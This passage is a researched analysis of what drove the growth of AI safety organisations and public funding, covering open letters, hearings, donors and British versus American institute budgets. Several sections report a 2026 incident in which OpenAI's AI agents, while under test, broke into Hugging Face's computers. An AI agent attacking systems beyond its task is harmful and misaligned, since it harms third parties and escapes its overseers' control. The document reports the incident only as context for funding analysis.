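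The analogy works best for harms that fall on a paying customer. A bank will pay to stop criminals from manipulating its chatbot. It has much less reason to pay for research on whether a future model might escape human control, because most of the harm from an escape would fall on other people. Commercial demand should therefore produce many security firms, some interpretability firms and very few groups that study the most extreme risks, unless the law makes companies pay for that work.

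Apollo's founder saw the attraction of venture capital in 2023. There are far more venture capitalists than AI safety donors, but a company that takes their money must eventually have a product. Donors and investors also overlap. Anthropic has given money to the Alignment Project, for example, and so has Halcyon Futures, which helped start Goodfire. The investments date from 2023 onwards, so they can't have caused the rise of 2021 and 2022, but they may explain part of the record number of foundings in 2024.

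### Did the 2026 breach bring in money?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, when the agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach attracted enormous attention and is the clearest test of whether incidents drive the growth of AI safety organisations and funding. If they do, people who start organisations, make grants or set budgets should cite the breach as a reason.

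| Money | Date | Status | Connection with the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research, $36 million | November 2025 | Committed | Eight months earlier |
| The Alignment Project, £27 million in total | By February 2026 | Committed | Five months earlier |
| Computing for Hugging Face's defences, $100 million | July 2026 | Requested | A direct response |
| Thinking Machines Lab's safety grants, up to $50,000 each in credits | August 2026 | Open to applicants | Linked to the company's own models |
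| Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants, $352 million | August 2026 | Committed | Explained by faster AI progress and expected new donors |
| OpenAI's cyberdefence programme, $1 billion | September 2026 | Announced | Follows the breach, but is not for AI safety research |

Only the request for computing is clearly a response to the breach. *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026) reports that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI for the computing on behalf of his platform's users. In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson promised a technical report and confirmed that the two sides had met, but made no commitment about the $100 million.

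OpenAI's much larger sum is for a different purpose, cyberdefence. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), the company will offer AI tools, training and technical help to operators of essential services, starting in the United States. The newspaper reports the pledge in the context of the breach, and the timing makes some connection likely. But the programme is for protecting utilities and similar bodies from attackers who use AI, and does not fund research into why OpenAI's own agents attacked another company. Part of the $1 billion will presumably be provided as OpenAI products.

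OpenAI's other main response was to strengthen the safeguards for its most advanced models, as Maundrill (2026) describes in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. This may well do more for safety than a grant programme would, but it doesn't create any new safety organisations or increase funding outside OpenAI.

The smaller research programmes have other origins. The AI developer Thinking Machines Lab presents its credits as a follow-up to releasing two models that anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The Alignment Project began with over £15 million in July 2025 and, according to UK AISI, had grown to £27 million when it announced its first 60 awards. That total includes $7.5 million from OpenAI (Business Today, *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, February 2026).

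Coefficient Giving's August grants are harder to rule out on timing alone, because the foundation can approve a grant within two weeks. But it began increasing its AI safety spending well before July, and the table lists the reasons it gives.

Redwood's role in investigating the breach suggests that incidents benefit organisations that already exist. OpenAI brought it in as one of two outside groups. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood was operating on $36 million from Coefficient. Coefficient had paid for the expertise before anyone knew what it would be needed for, and a group founded in August could not have done the investigation. The policy window theory also predicts that existing organisations will benefit in the weeks after a shock.

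No new AI safety organisation appears to have cited the breach by early October 2026, nor does any government appear to have cited it for a budget line. Less than three months had passed, though, and a small grant or a new group can easily go unnoticed for that long. Founders need time to find partners and money, and legislatures mostly set budgets annually, so any effect on public funding is more likely to show in 2027.

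## Did open letters, hearings and declarations lead to new organisations?

A letter, hearing or declaration could lead someone to start an organisation in at least four ways, and each should leave different evidence.

- It makes a view respectable. Researchers who had kept quiet would start to publish or hold workshops, and some would mention the signatures as the reason.
- It gathers recruits. Applications for grants, jobs or volunteer work would jump, and many applicants would have no earlier connection with AI safety.
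- It draws donors. Donors would give soon afterwards and cite the event in explaining their grants.
- It shows founders that officials will listen. Most of the new groups would work on policy or advocacy.

The most convincing case would be a founder who had no plans to start an organisation before the letter, hearing or declaration, acted soon after it and gave it as a reason. Someone who had already left a job to work on AI risk can't have been responding to a later letter, though the letter may have made it easier to raise money.

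These are the main signals to check:

| Signal | Date | People or governments behind it | Request | What happened to the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter on robust and beneficial AI | January 2015 | Over 70 scientists at first, 11,251 people in the end | More research | Donors paid for 37 projects |
| Pause letter | March 2023 | 31,810 people, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk | A pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4 | No leading company paused |
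| Senate hearing | May 2023 | Witnesses including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI | Altman proposed licences for the most capable models | No licensing law followed |
| Extinction statement | May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | Too general to check |
| Senate AI forums | September to December 2023 | Senators and invited executives, researchers and campaigners | Advice on legislation | A policy roadmap in May 2024 |
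| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union | Cooperation on the risks of advanced AI | Further summits |
| Superintelligence statement | October 2025 | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Steve Wozniak and others | A ban until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe and the public supports it | No ban |

### Puerto Rico and the 2015 letter

The 2015 letter is the easiest of these to study, because no government was yet spending money on AI safety and ChatGPT was almost eight years away. In January the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico for leading AI academics, companies and safety researchers. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, dates the resulting letter to 11 January. The first signatories included all three founders of DeepMind. The signatories wanted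 more research and did not ask for restrictions.

Four days later, CSER (2015) announced that Musk had given $10 million for a research grants programme. Musk credited the signatories. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes him as saying that he was committing the money because leading researchers thought AI safety was important and he agreed with them.

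Musk did not need the letter to learn that AI might be dangerous, even though his gift looks like a response to it. He was already an adviser to CSER, which lists him among the people who signed. He may have learned in Puerto Rico that mainstream researchers were willing to work on the problem. The number of signatures can't have mattered much to him either, because most people signed after he had made his gift. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, counted over 8,000 signatures five years later, and Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) now shows 11,251.

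Open Philanthropy is a better test because it had not yet made up its mind. It had begun investigating AI risk and wanted to know what mainstream computer scientists thought of the arguments in *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. When staff heard about the Puerto Rico conference, they paused the investigation and sent two people. Open Philanthropy later called the conference "a major update". The letter had persuaded its staff that a wide range of experts saw real risks and thought useful research could start right away. The staff made AI one of several second-rank priorities, below biosecurity.

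Within the year, Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to Musk's grants programme. In September, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015) reported that Open Philanthropy had raised the priority of this work since making the grant. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, the staff came to think the cause might deserve a full-time hire and took on Daniel Dewey for a trial period to explore it.

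The letter had a clearer effect on a donor than any other signal did, and that donor, Open Philanthropy, later became the largest in the field. But Open Philanthropy was already asking the question the letter answered, and might have reached the same answer some months later through its own interviews with computer scientists. Musk's gift also made the foundation hesitate, because it was unsure what would be left to fund.

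The grants produced few organisations. Nearly 300 teams applied, and 37 shared about $7 million, an average of roughly $190,000 each for up to three years. Most of the money paid for research projects at existing institutions. The announcement also listed a new Oxford–Cambridge centre for AI policy, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An Astounding Year* (2015) says Bostrom received $1.5 million to start it. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes a £1 million grant, apparently the same money, to two existing institutes. The centre could therefore count as a new organisation or as an expansion of existing ones.

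Not all of the grantees' work can be credited to the programme. Open Philanthropy thought some of the projects would probably have found other funding, though it doubted that most would. It also reported that some strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn between rounds, perhaps because the grants were too small to justify the work of applying. As a result, research on deep learning, the method behind today's language models, was under-represented.

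Three of the grantees later started organisations. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016, Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021, and Owain Evans founded Truthful AI. That is a lot for a small programme, but it is weak evidence that the letter recruited them, because Russell was one of its first signatories and Christiano had already worked with MIRI on a theoretical problem. The money probably helped people who were already interested to do more.

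The letter may have done more for respectability. MIRI reckoned that a year before its July 2015 post, fewer than five people in the world had worked full-time on AI alignment. Its representative had flown to Puerto Rico expecting to argue about whether superintelligent machines were a risk at all, and found broad agreement instead. In the same year, two major machine learning conferences planned their first sessions on AI safety. MIRI expected interest to grow and set up six workshops and a summer fellowship to find new researchers. Two had agreed to join by July, when MIRI had a research team of three. (It published this cheerful account the day before its summer fundraiser.)

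MIRI already existed and made use of the new interest, which fits the policy window theory. New organisations are harder to attribute to the letter. Belfield lists nine groups that appeared between December 2014 and November 2017, including OpenAI, Russell's centre and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but does not try to show that the letter caused any of them. One of the nine predates the letter, and several deal mainly with discrimination and other present harms. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the Future of Life Institute and AI Impacts both began in 2014, before the conference. The founding rate did not surge until 2021. If the letter had a large effect on how many organisations were founded, most of it came through Open Philanthropy's later grants.

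### The signals of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter shows 31,810 signatures. Six months later, the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) claimed that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", but the institute wrote the letter and is not a neutral judge of its effect. The letter was famous, and MIT Technology Review's *What’s changed since the “pause AI” letter six months ago?* (2023) revisited it that September. But people had been talking about ChatGPT since November 2022, and the letter's central demand refers to GPT-4 by name, so any effect that followed the letter was partly due to the models that prompted it.

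Belfield's earlier examples help explain why the companies ignored the request. In April 2018 some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. That year, 50 researchers also threatened to stop working with KAIST, a South Korean university, over a suspected autonomous weapons project, and KAIST soon promised not to work on such weapons. In both cases the signatories could withhold something the other side needed, whereas most people who signed the pause letter had no such power over OpenAI or Google.

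A letter can fail to get what its signatories want and still encourage people to start organisations. The Senate hearing on 16 May was more likely than a letter to convince founders that officials would listen. Altman told the senators that the government should license the most capable models, and the Center for AI Policy, which opened in 2023 to lobby Congress, made licensing its main proposal. Its timing and work are consistent with the hearing having encouraged its founders.

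Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine forums after the hearing, mostly behind closed doors. He and three other senators published a roadmap for legislation the next May. No new AI safety organisation is known to have started because of the forums.

The extinction statement of 30 May was a single sentence, so it could hardly have steered founders towards a particular kind of work. It most likely made AI safety more respectable, since anyone starting a group could then tell donors that Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies took the risk of extinction seriously. That may have been very useful, but it would leave little trace in public records, and no founder discussed here mentions it.

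Governments including those of the United States and China agreed in the Bletchley Declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or accidental. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies, while accepting that countries might take different approaches. They also mentioned safety testing and the need for more expertise in government, and supported an international research network on the safety of the most advanced AI.

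The Declaration came with no money or new office, so its wording is unlikely to have led to new organisations. Even the London Initiative for Safe AI, whose founders cited the summit, opened in September, before any text existed.

The counts of new organisations modestly support the signal theory. The number of new policy and advocacy groups rose after 2022, when the theory predicts it would, but the numbers are so small that the jump in 2024 could easily be chance. The counts also can't be used to distinguish the effect of one signal from that of another.

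### What the founders of advocacy groups had been doing

Of all the new groups, PauseAI looks most like a product of the pause letter, but its leaders do not credit the letter when they describe its early years. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started it as a Discord server within about two months of the letter, and its central demand is a pause. He had already been worried about AI since reading *Superintelligence*. Maxime Fournes, who now runs the organisation, became convinced of the danger in 2023 after about ten years in deep learning, then spent about six months working out what to do. He does not give a letter as his reason either.

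Two other founders had started working in the field earlier. Andrea Miotti worked on AI policy at Conjecture, an AI safety company, before he founded ControlAI in 2023. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 to do research that would help policymakers understand how AI could evade human control, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. He later launched Palisade Research. The events of 2023 cannot explain his change of career, though political interest that year gave him a larger audience.

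It is harder to tell what led to the AI Policy Institute. Daniel Colson founded it in 2023, and by August it was publishing polls of what Americans thought about AI. It aims to turn public concern into regulation, which makes much more sense once legislators have started to ask what voters want. The Senate hearing is consistent with that explanation, but so is the release of ChatGPT.

| Organisation | Founder | Earlier involvement | Does a signal fit as a trigger? |
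|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Joep Meindertsma | Worried since reading *Superintelligence* | Yes, by its date and its demand |
| ControlAI | Andrea Miotti | AI policy work at Conjecture | Perhaps for the timing |
| AI Policy Institute | Daniel Colson | Unclear | Perhaps, but ChatGPT fits equally well |
| Palisade Research | Jeffrey Ladish | Left Anthropic in 2022 to study the problem | Not for his decision to do this work |

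No founder in these accounts names a letter, hearing or declaration as the reason for starting. This is only weak evidence that they didn't lead to new organisations, since what founders say is a poor guide to their motives. The letters, hearings and declarations of 2023 plausibly affected when worried people acted and what kind of group they started, but seem to have caused few of the worries.

PauseAI's popular demand for a pause also evidently attracted volunteers much more easily than it attracted the field's large donors. By 2026 the organisation had groups in more than 15 countries, and around 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. But it raised less than $600,000 over its first three years, and in mid-2026 its leaders expected the money to run out in October.

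### Did the warnings cause government action?

The fullest case for the influence of such signals is *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, an unreviewed preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), which argues that expert warnings "triggered rapid political action". It traces a sequence from the pause letter and the extinction statement to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which made developers share safety test results with the government. The sequence continues with the Bletchley summit, the British and American AI safety institutes, and an international network of such institutes in 2024. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute.

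That is a sequence, and Roussel and colleagues do not test whether the first steps caused the later ones. Most of their paper is about something else, a game-theory model of two states that can either race to build superintelligence or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which harms both sides. If the rival is pausing, a state does best to pause as well when

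C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − *e*^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × L − 1

C is the harm from losing control of the AI, relative to the benefit of winning safely. W is the advantage of winning over losing, from 0 to 1. s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, set at 0.85, and σ is uncertainty about the technology. L is the state's chance of losing when both sides choose the same policy.

In a winner-takes-all contest between two evenly matched states, with σ at 0.1, each state would join a pause if it thought a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. To pause while its rival raced, it would have to think the catastrophe about 8.9 times as bad. Warnings could matter a great deal in such a model because they might raise leaders' estimate of C, how bad a catastrophe would be. But the modellers choose the value of C, so the model provides no evidence on whether any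 letter raised it.

Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls to argue that the perceived cost is rising. In 2023, 43 per cent of people in a YouGov poll were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and 61 per cent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said that it posed risks to humanity. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Respondents answered a different question in each poll, so the results don't show a trend. The Reuters/Ipsos poll, from May 2023, also can't corroborate the 2025 result, although Roussel and colleagues use it to do so.

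Other evidence suggests that the letters reflected a change that had already begun. Britain announced its Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, before the Senate hearing and the extinction statement. That was about a month after the pause letter, which is very little time to plan a new government body. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* attributes the executive order and the British institute to an "inside game", in which people who cared about AI safety took jobs in government, think tanks and AI companies and argued for caution from there. That approach was years old by 2023. CSET, for example, opened in Washington in 2019.

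The two explanations can be combined. Advisers inside government may have had proposals ready, and public alarm may have made it easier for ministers to accept them. This is more plausible than the view that a letter moved governments by itself, or that the advisers would have succeeded just as fast without any publicity. If so, the content of the policies came mostly from people who were already in place.

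Roussel and colleagues' evidence is about states, so even if the letters did trigger all of this government action, they could have had little effect on how many organisations were founded outside government. Meyer and Minkoff found that more American civil rights groups were founded after media coverage, but fewer in years when the president spoke favourably about the cause. If AI safety works the same way, the pause letter would have encouraged new groups, while the summit and the executive order would have led existing groups to concentrate on lobbying.

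### Whether the attention lasted

General support for regulating AI has held up. Transformer reports that the share of people in Britain who told the Ada Lovelace Institute that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent two years later. Both surveys asked the same question, which makes this better evidence than comparing answers to different questions, but people can want rules for AI without fearing extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships.

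Campaigners now pay for much of the attention they get. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views across 2025 and the first months of 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration with a popular channel drew 1.6 million views. The Future of Life Institute, eleven years after its first letter, was planning to spend $100,000 a month on creators of videos and other content about AI safety. The high cost of reaching people suggests that the letters did not create lasting public interest in the most extreme risks.

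Protests have stayed small too. The head of PauseAI US, which is separate from PauseAI, explained that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". About 300 people joined a march in London in February 2026, which PauseAI describes as the largest AI safety protest so far. That is less than one per cent of the number who signed the pause letter, though only some signatories live near London.

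Politicians' interest can also fade or change direction. President Trump rescinded the executive order, the most concrete American measure in Roussel and colleagues' sequence. When PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament in February 2026, one member told the organisers that she agreed with them but could not act without more public support. Such a response gives a founder a reason to build a campaign, but that reason is officials' current unwillingness to act.

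The October 2025 statement on superintelligence has so far led to no ban, and no new organisation is known to cite it. It had some of the same famous signatories as the pause letter and made a stronger demand, so potential founders may have learned little from it. It is too soon to judge the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", which came out in the same month as the Hugging Face breach. Unless founders explain their reasons, it will be very hard to tell which of the two prompted any groups that appear in the coming year.

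## Why has public funding differed between Britain and the United States?

Officials in London and Washington saw much the same signals in 2023. The open letters were international, and the Senate held its hearing and forums in Washington, so the American government was, if anything, closer to the debate. Yet by September 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had an annual budget of about £66 million and the equivalent American agency had $10 million, according to *AI oversight*, a newspaper column in Mint. Britain's budget was more than eight times as large. Since Britain has about a fifth of America's population, it was spending around forty times as much per person.

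The funding gap between the two governments is smaller than the gap between their institutes. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, which also does other AI research. For fiscal 2026, the year to September 2026, Congress instructed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, and up to $10 million on work through the institute, according to Federal Budget IQ. Counting the whole $55 million would cut Britain's lead to about three to two, but it would overstate American spending on AI safety, because much of NIST's AI work concerns ordinary technical standards.

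### Britain's taskforce, summit and institute

In its review of foreign and defence policy on 13 March 2023, the British government first promised a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The pause letter is dated nine days later, so it can't have given ministers the idea, though it may have affected what they did next.

| Date in 2023 | What the government did | Best-known letters and hearings by then |
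|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Promised a taskforce | None |
| 24 April | Announced £100 million for it | Pause letter |
| 7 June | Announced an international summit on AI safety | Pause letter, Senate hearing, extinction statement |
| 18 June | Named Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce | The same |
| September | Renamed the taskforce and published its first progress report | The same |
| November | Held the summit at Bletchley Park and launched the institute | The same, with the Senate forums under way |

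At first the taskforce was as much an industrial project as a safety one. Ministers presented the £100 million as a way to help Britain build and adopt safe AI, in a field that American companies dominated. The emphasis shifted towards safety over the next two months. The choice of Hogarth as leader fits that shift, since he was a technology investor who had publicly called in April for a slower race to build the most powerful systems.

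The taskforce published its progress report 81 days after his appointment. By then Yoshua Bengio had joined its advisory board, and its new researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison of the institutes by the Centre for Future Generations, reports these details. It attributes the speed to a flexible, start-up-like way of working that drew on lessons from the pandemic, and to strong support from the prime minister, Rishi Sunak.

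Signals are more likely to have influenced the decision to hold a summit. Sunak announced it eight days after the extinction statement, when AI risk was getting wide news coverage. Eight days is very little time to plan an international meeting, though, and a summit had other benefits. It let a middle-sized country help set the agenda for a technology in which it did not lead, and it gave the taskforce a deadline. Ministers may have launched the institute in the same month as the summit because they did not want to invite other governments to discuss the dangers of AI while their own response was still a temporary body.

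Sunak lost the July 2024 general election to Labour, which had promised binding rules for the companies that make the most advanced models. The Centre for Future Generations thought such rules might damage the institute's relations with those companies, which gave it access to their models voluntarily. Five months after the election, Leicht judged in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that the new government was mostly keeping the Conservatives' commitments.

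In February 2025 Labour renamed the body the AI Security Institute to stress threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, but did not cut its funding. According to Mint, the government gave the institute £240 million that year. This presumably covers several years, since it would last a little over three and a half years at £66 million a year.

Sources also describe the original £100 million in two ways. The table in the Centre for Future Generations' comparison lists £100 million secured until 2030, while the text describes an initial investment of more than £100 million and a promise to keep the institute's yearly funding at the 2024/25 level until 2030. The second description fits the later budgets much better, since £100 million spread evenly to 2030 would be only about £14 million a year. If that description is right, the British government caught up with private donors faster than an even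 spread would suggest.

The latest increase came in the Budget of 28 October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the institute an additional £120 million but does not specify a period. The same announcement promises a smaller body, the AI Economics Institute, £23 million over three years. If the £120 million also covers three years, the institute's annual budget would rise from £66 million to about £106 million. If it covers only one year, the budget for that year would be £186 million.

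*Budget Bytes* (2026), by the trade association techUK, lists more than £415 million of new money for AI security, of which about 29 per cent goes to the institute. The rest is £165 million for AI and biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in essential computer systems, and £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to defend against attacks. These programmes protect the country from people who misuse AI, or use AI to protect it from other threats. They mostly don't study whether advanced AI systems are themselves safe.

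The Budget also contains £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Of all public budget lines, this is the one most closely related to the Hugging Face breach, which happened only about three months earlier. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an agency report in The Straits Times, mentions the recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic alongside the institute's £120 million, but it doesn't quote a minister giving them as the reason. The National Cyber Security Centre had already announced one part of the package, the Cyber Shield, in May, two months before the breach, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026).

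### How ministers can spend without a new law

Britain did all of this without passing a law about the institute. The Treasury (the finance ministry) sets each department's budget for several years in a spending review, and the chancellor can add to it in the annual Budget. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose ministers can hire staff and sign contracts under powers they already have. The institute can test models that companies share voluntarily without a new law, but ministers would need an act of Parliament to force companies to hand over their models.

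Parliament still has to authorise the spending, normally through two Supply and Appropriation Acts a year. The one in summer sets a total for each department, and the one in early spring adjusts the totals and advances some money for the next year. MPs can vote to reduce or reject a sum but cannot propose a larger one, and a government with a majority can count on MPs approving its figures. Neither act lists the institute's funding separately, so opponents cannot single it out. Agreement between the prime minister, the chancellor and the responsible minister is therefore enough to get something funded.

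Under the same arrangement, a future chancellor could shrink the institute as quickly as earlier ones enlarged it, because no statute protects it. Leicht argues that AI safety advocates should have used the attention of 2023 to build such institutions, fund them and write them into law, rather than to press for early regulation. That is sensible advice, but the British institute survived a change of government without a law behind it, perhaps partly because neither party had come to oppose it.

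### Ten million dollars a year

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The order included a rule on sharing safety test results and required NIST to write guidance on evaluating AI. In November the administration set up the AI Safety Institute at NIST. The order provided no funding, so the institute presumably began with whatever resources NIST could spare.

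The American institute got its first director in February 2024, nearly eight months after the British taskforce. Once it had a leader, it recruited at a similar pace, hiring Paul Christiano as head of AI safety about 74 days later. The lasting difference was in money. The American institute received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The 2025 amount hardly required a decision, because Congress passed no regular spending bills for that year and extended the previous year's levels instead.

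Nearly everything else about the institute changed in that time. President Trump revoked Biden's order in his first week back in office, in January 2025. On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists its new tasks, including voluntary agreements with developers, tests for capabilities that could threaten national security, and assessments of foreign AI systems. Apart from the emphasis on foreign systems, these tasks are similar to the British institute's.

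Britain and the United States removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes within four months of each other. One institute's budget then grew while the other's stayed the same, so the names are a poor indicator of funding.

In his first full budget request, for fiscal 2026, Trump proposed deep cuts at the Commerce Department and several science agencies. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reports that appropriators mostly ignored the request. NIST got $1.85 billion, according to Federal Budget IQ. That was $492 million more than Trump had requested and $392 million (about 27 per cent) more than the year before, but none of the increase went to CAISI.

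The instructions called for "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work but only "up to" $10 million for CAISI, so NIST could have spent less than $10 million on the centre and still have followed them.

In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill to put CAISI into law. The bill came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would authorise $20 million a year, but even if it passed, CAISI would receive that money only if Congress separately appropriated it.

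Obernolte thought CAISI would eventually need about $100 million a year. He proposed an amendment with that figure, then withdrew it because he couldn't yet say what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. At a hearing in July, in the same week that OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, Obernolte cited the breach as proof that the centre's work was urgent. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed that CAISI could use more resources. He said the experts it needs can easily earn more at private companies, so he hoped to recruit them for limited periods.

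Agreement among these three did not produce more money that year. Congress had passed no regular spending bills for fiscal 2027 when the year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A stopgap law that Trump had signed on 2 September funded programmes until 11 December, largely at the 2026 level. That means about $2 million for CAISI over those ten weeks.

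The Senate's plans for the rest of the year are no more promising. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its spending bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and no separate figure for the centre. If that total covers the same items as the $1.85 billion for 2026, it would be a cut of about two-fifths. The bill was still a committee draft in mid-November, so the figure could change.

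The centre also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST then became acting director as well. These details come from 24-ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*, an Albanian account of an Associated Press investigation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), from the same investigation, adds that the centre has stopped publishing its research. In August members of Congress began to ask why it had stopped. Without published research, the centre will find it harder to persuade appropriators to increase its funding.

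### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents this as the start of an era of "super intelligence". CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On the same day, the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising internal controls and outside audits. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) quotes Trump calling the accord "morally binding" and describes it as a commitment to self-police.

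The accord brought no public money. Companies that keep their promises will have to pay auditors, and some of that money may go to AI safety organisations that do audits. But the accord could weaken the case for a larger CAISSI if officials come to see private audits as a substitute for government tests.

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and, among others, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the force, which is under Clayton, has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. It will also suggest how agencies could use their existing legal powers to respond better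 to breaches and hacks.

The force has no known appropriation, and its leaders already have government jobs and staffs. Trump had said he would model it on the Space Force, the military service Congress created in his first term. But the Space Force received $32 billion in fiscal 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

The new force could still lead to spending later. Its report should be ready around the start of February 2027, about when the president is due to send Congress his next budget request, so a recommendation to expand CAISSI would be well timed. But Trump's first instruction to the force was to keep America ahead in AI, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", so the force may well recommend something else.

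Meanwhile, the White House has taken more control of CAISSI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited the cyber director to help manage the centre about six months earlier. By November the centre's officials had been reporting informally to a White House office at the administration's request, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, but there was no sign of more money by December.

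### What each government promised and provided

The public record is fullest for British promises and American appropriations. Outlays are missing for both countries.

| Year | Country | Announced or requested | Appropriated | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Britain | £100 million for the taskforce | Within the department's total | Not known |
| 2023 | United States | Executive order and institute, with no new money | None for the institute | Not known |
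| 2024 | Britain | Yearly funding to stay level until 2030 | Within the department's total | Not known |
| Fiscal 2024 | United States | Request not known | $10 million | Not known |
| 2025 | Britain | £240 million | Within the department's total | Not known |
| Fiscal 2025 | United States | Request not known | $10 million | Not known |
| 2026 | Britain | A further £120 million, period not stated | Within the department's total | Not known; yearly budget about £66 million |
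| Fiscal 2026 | United States | Request for CAISI not known; smaller total sought for NIST | Up to $10 million | Not known |
| Fiscal 2027, to 11 December | United States | $20 million a year in a House bill, not an appropriation | Stopgap, at about $10 million a year | Not known |

The British sums should not be added up, because the £240 million may include money the government already promised when it committed to keeping funding level until 2030, and nobody outside the Treasury can tell how the £120 million will be divided between years. The American sums are easier to add and total $30 million over three years, which is less than half of what the British institute gets in one year.

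### Which explanations fit

The signals of 2023 were not enough to produce a large government budget for AI safety, because the United States had the same signals and did not create one. Comparing two countries can't show which of the dozens of differences between them matters. Changes within each country help somewhat, because many of those differences stayed the same while a government, an official or a name changed.

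Industry lobbying is the easiest explanation to doubt, because part of the industry wanted more funding for the institutes in both countries and only Britain provided it. techUK, the British technology trade body, asked for more money for the institute in its submission before the Budget and called the result "a welcome win". OpenAI asked for more funding and support for CAISI, according to the Albanian account of the Associated Press investigation.

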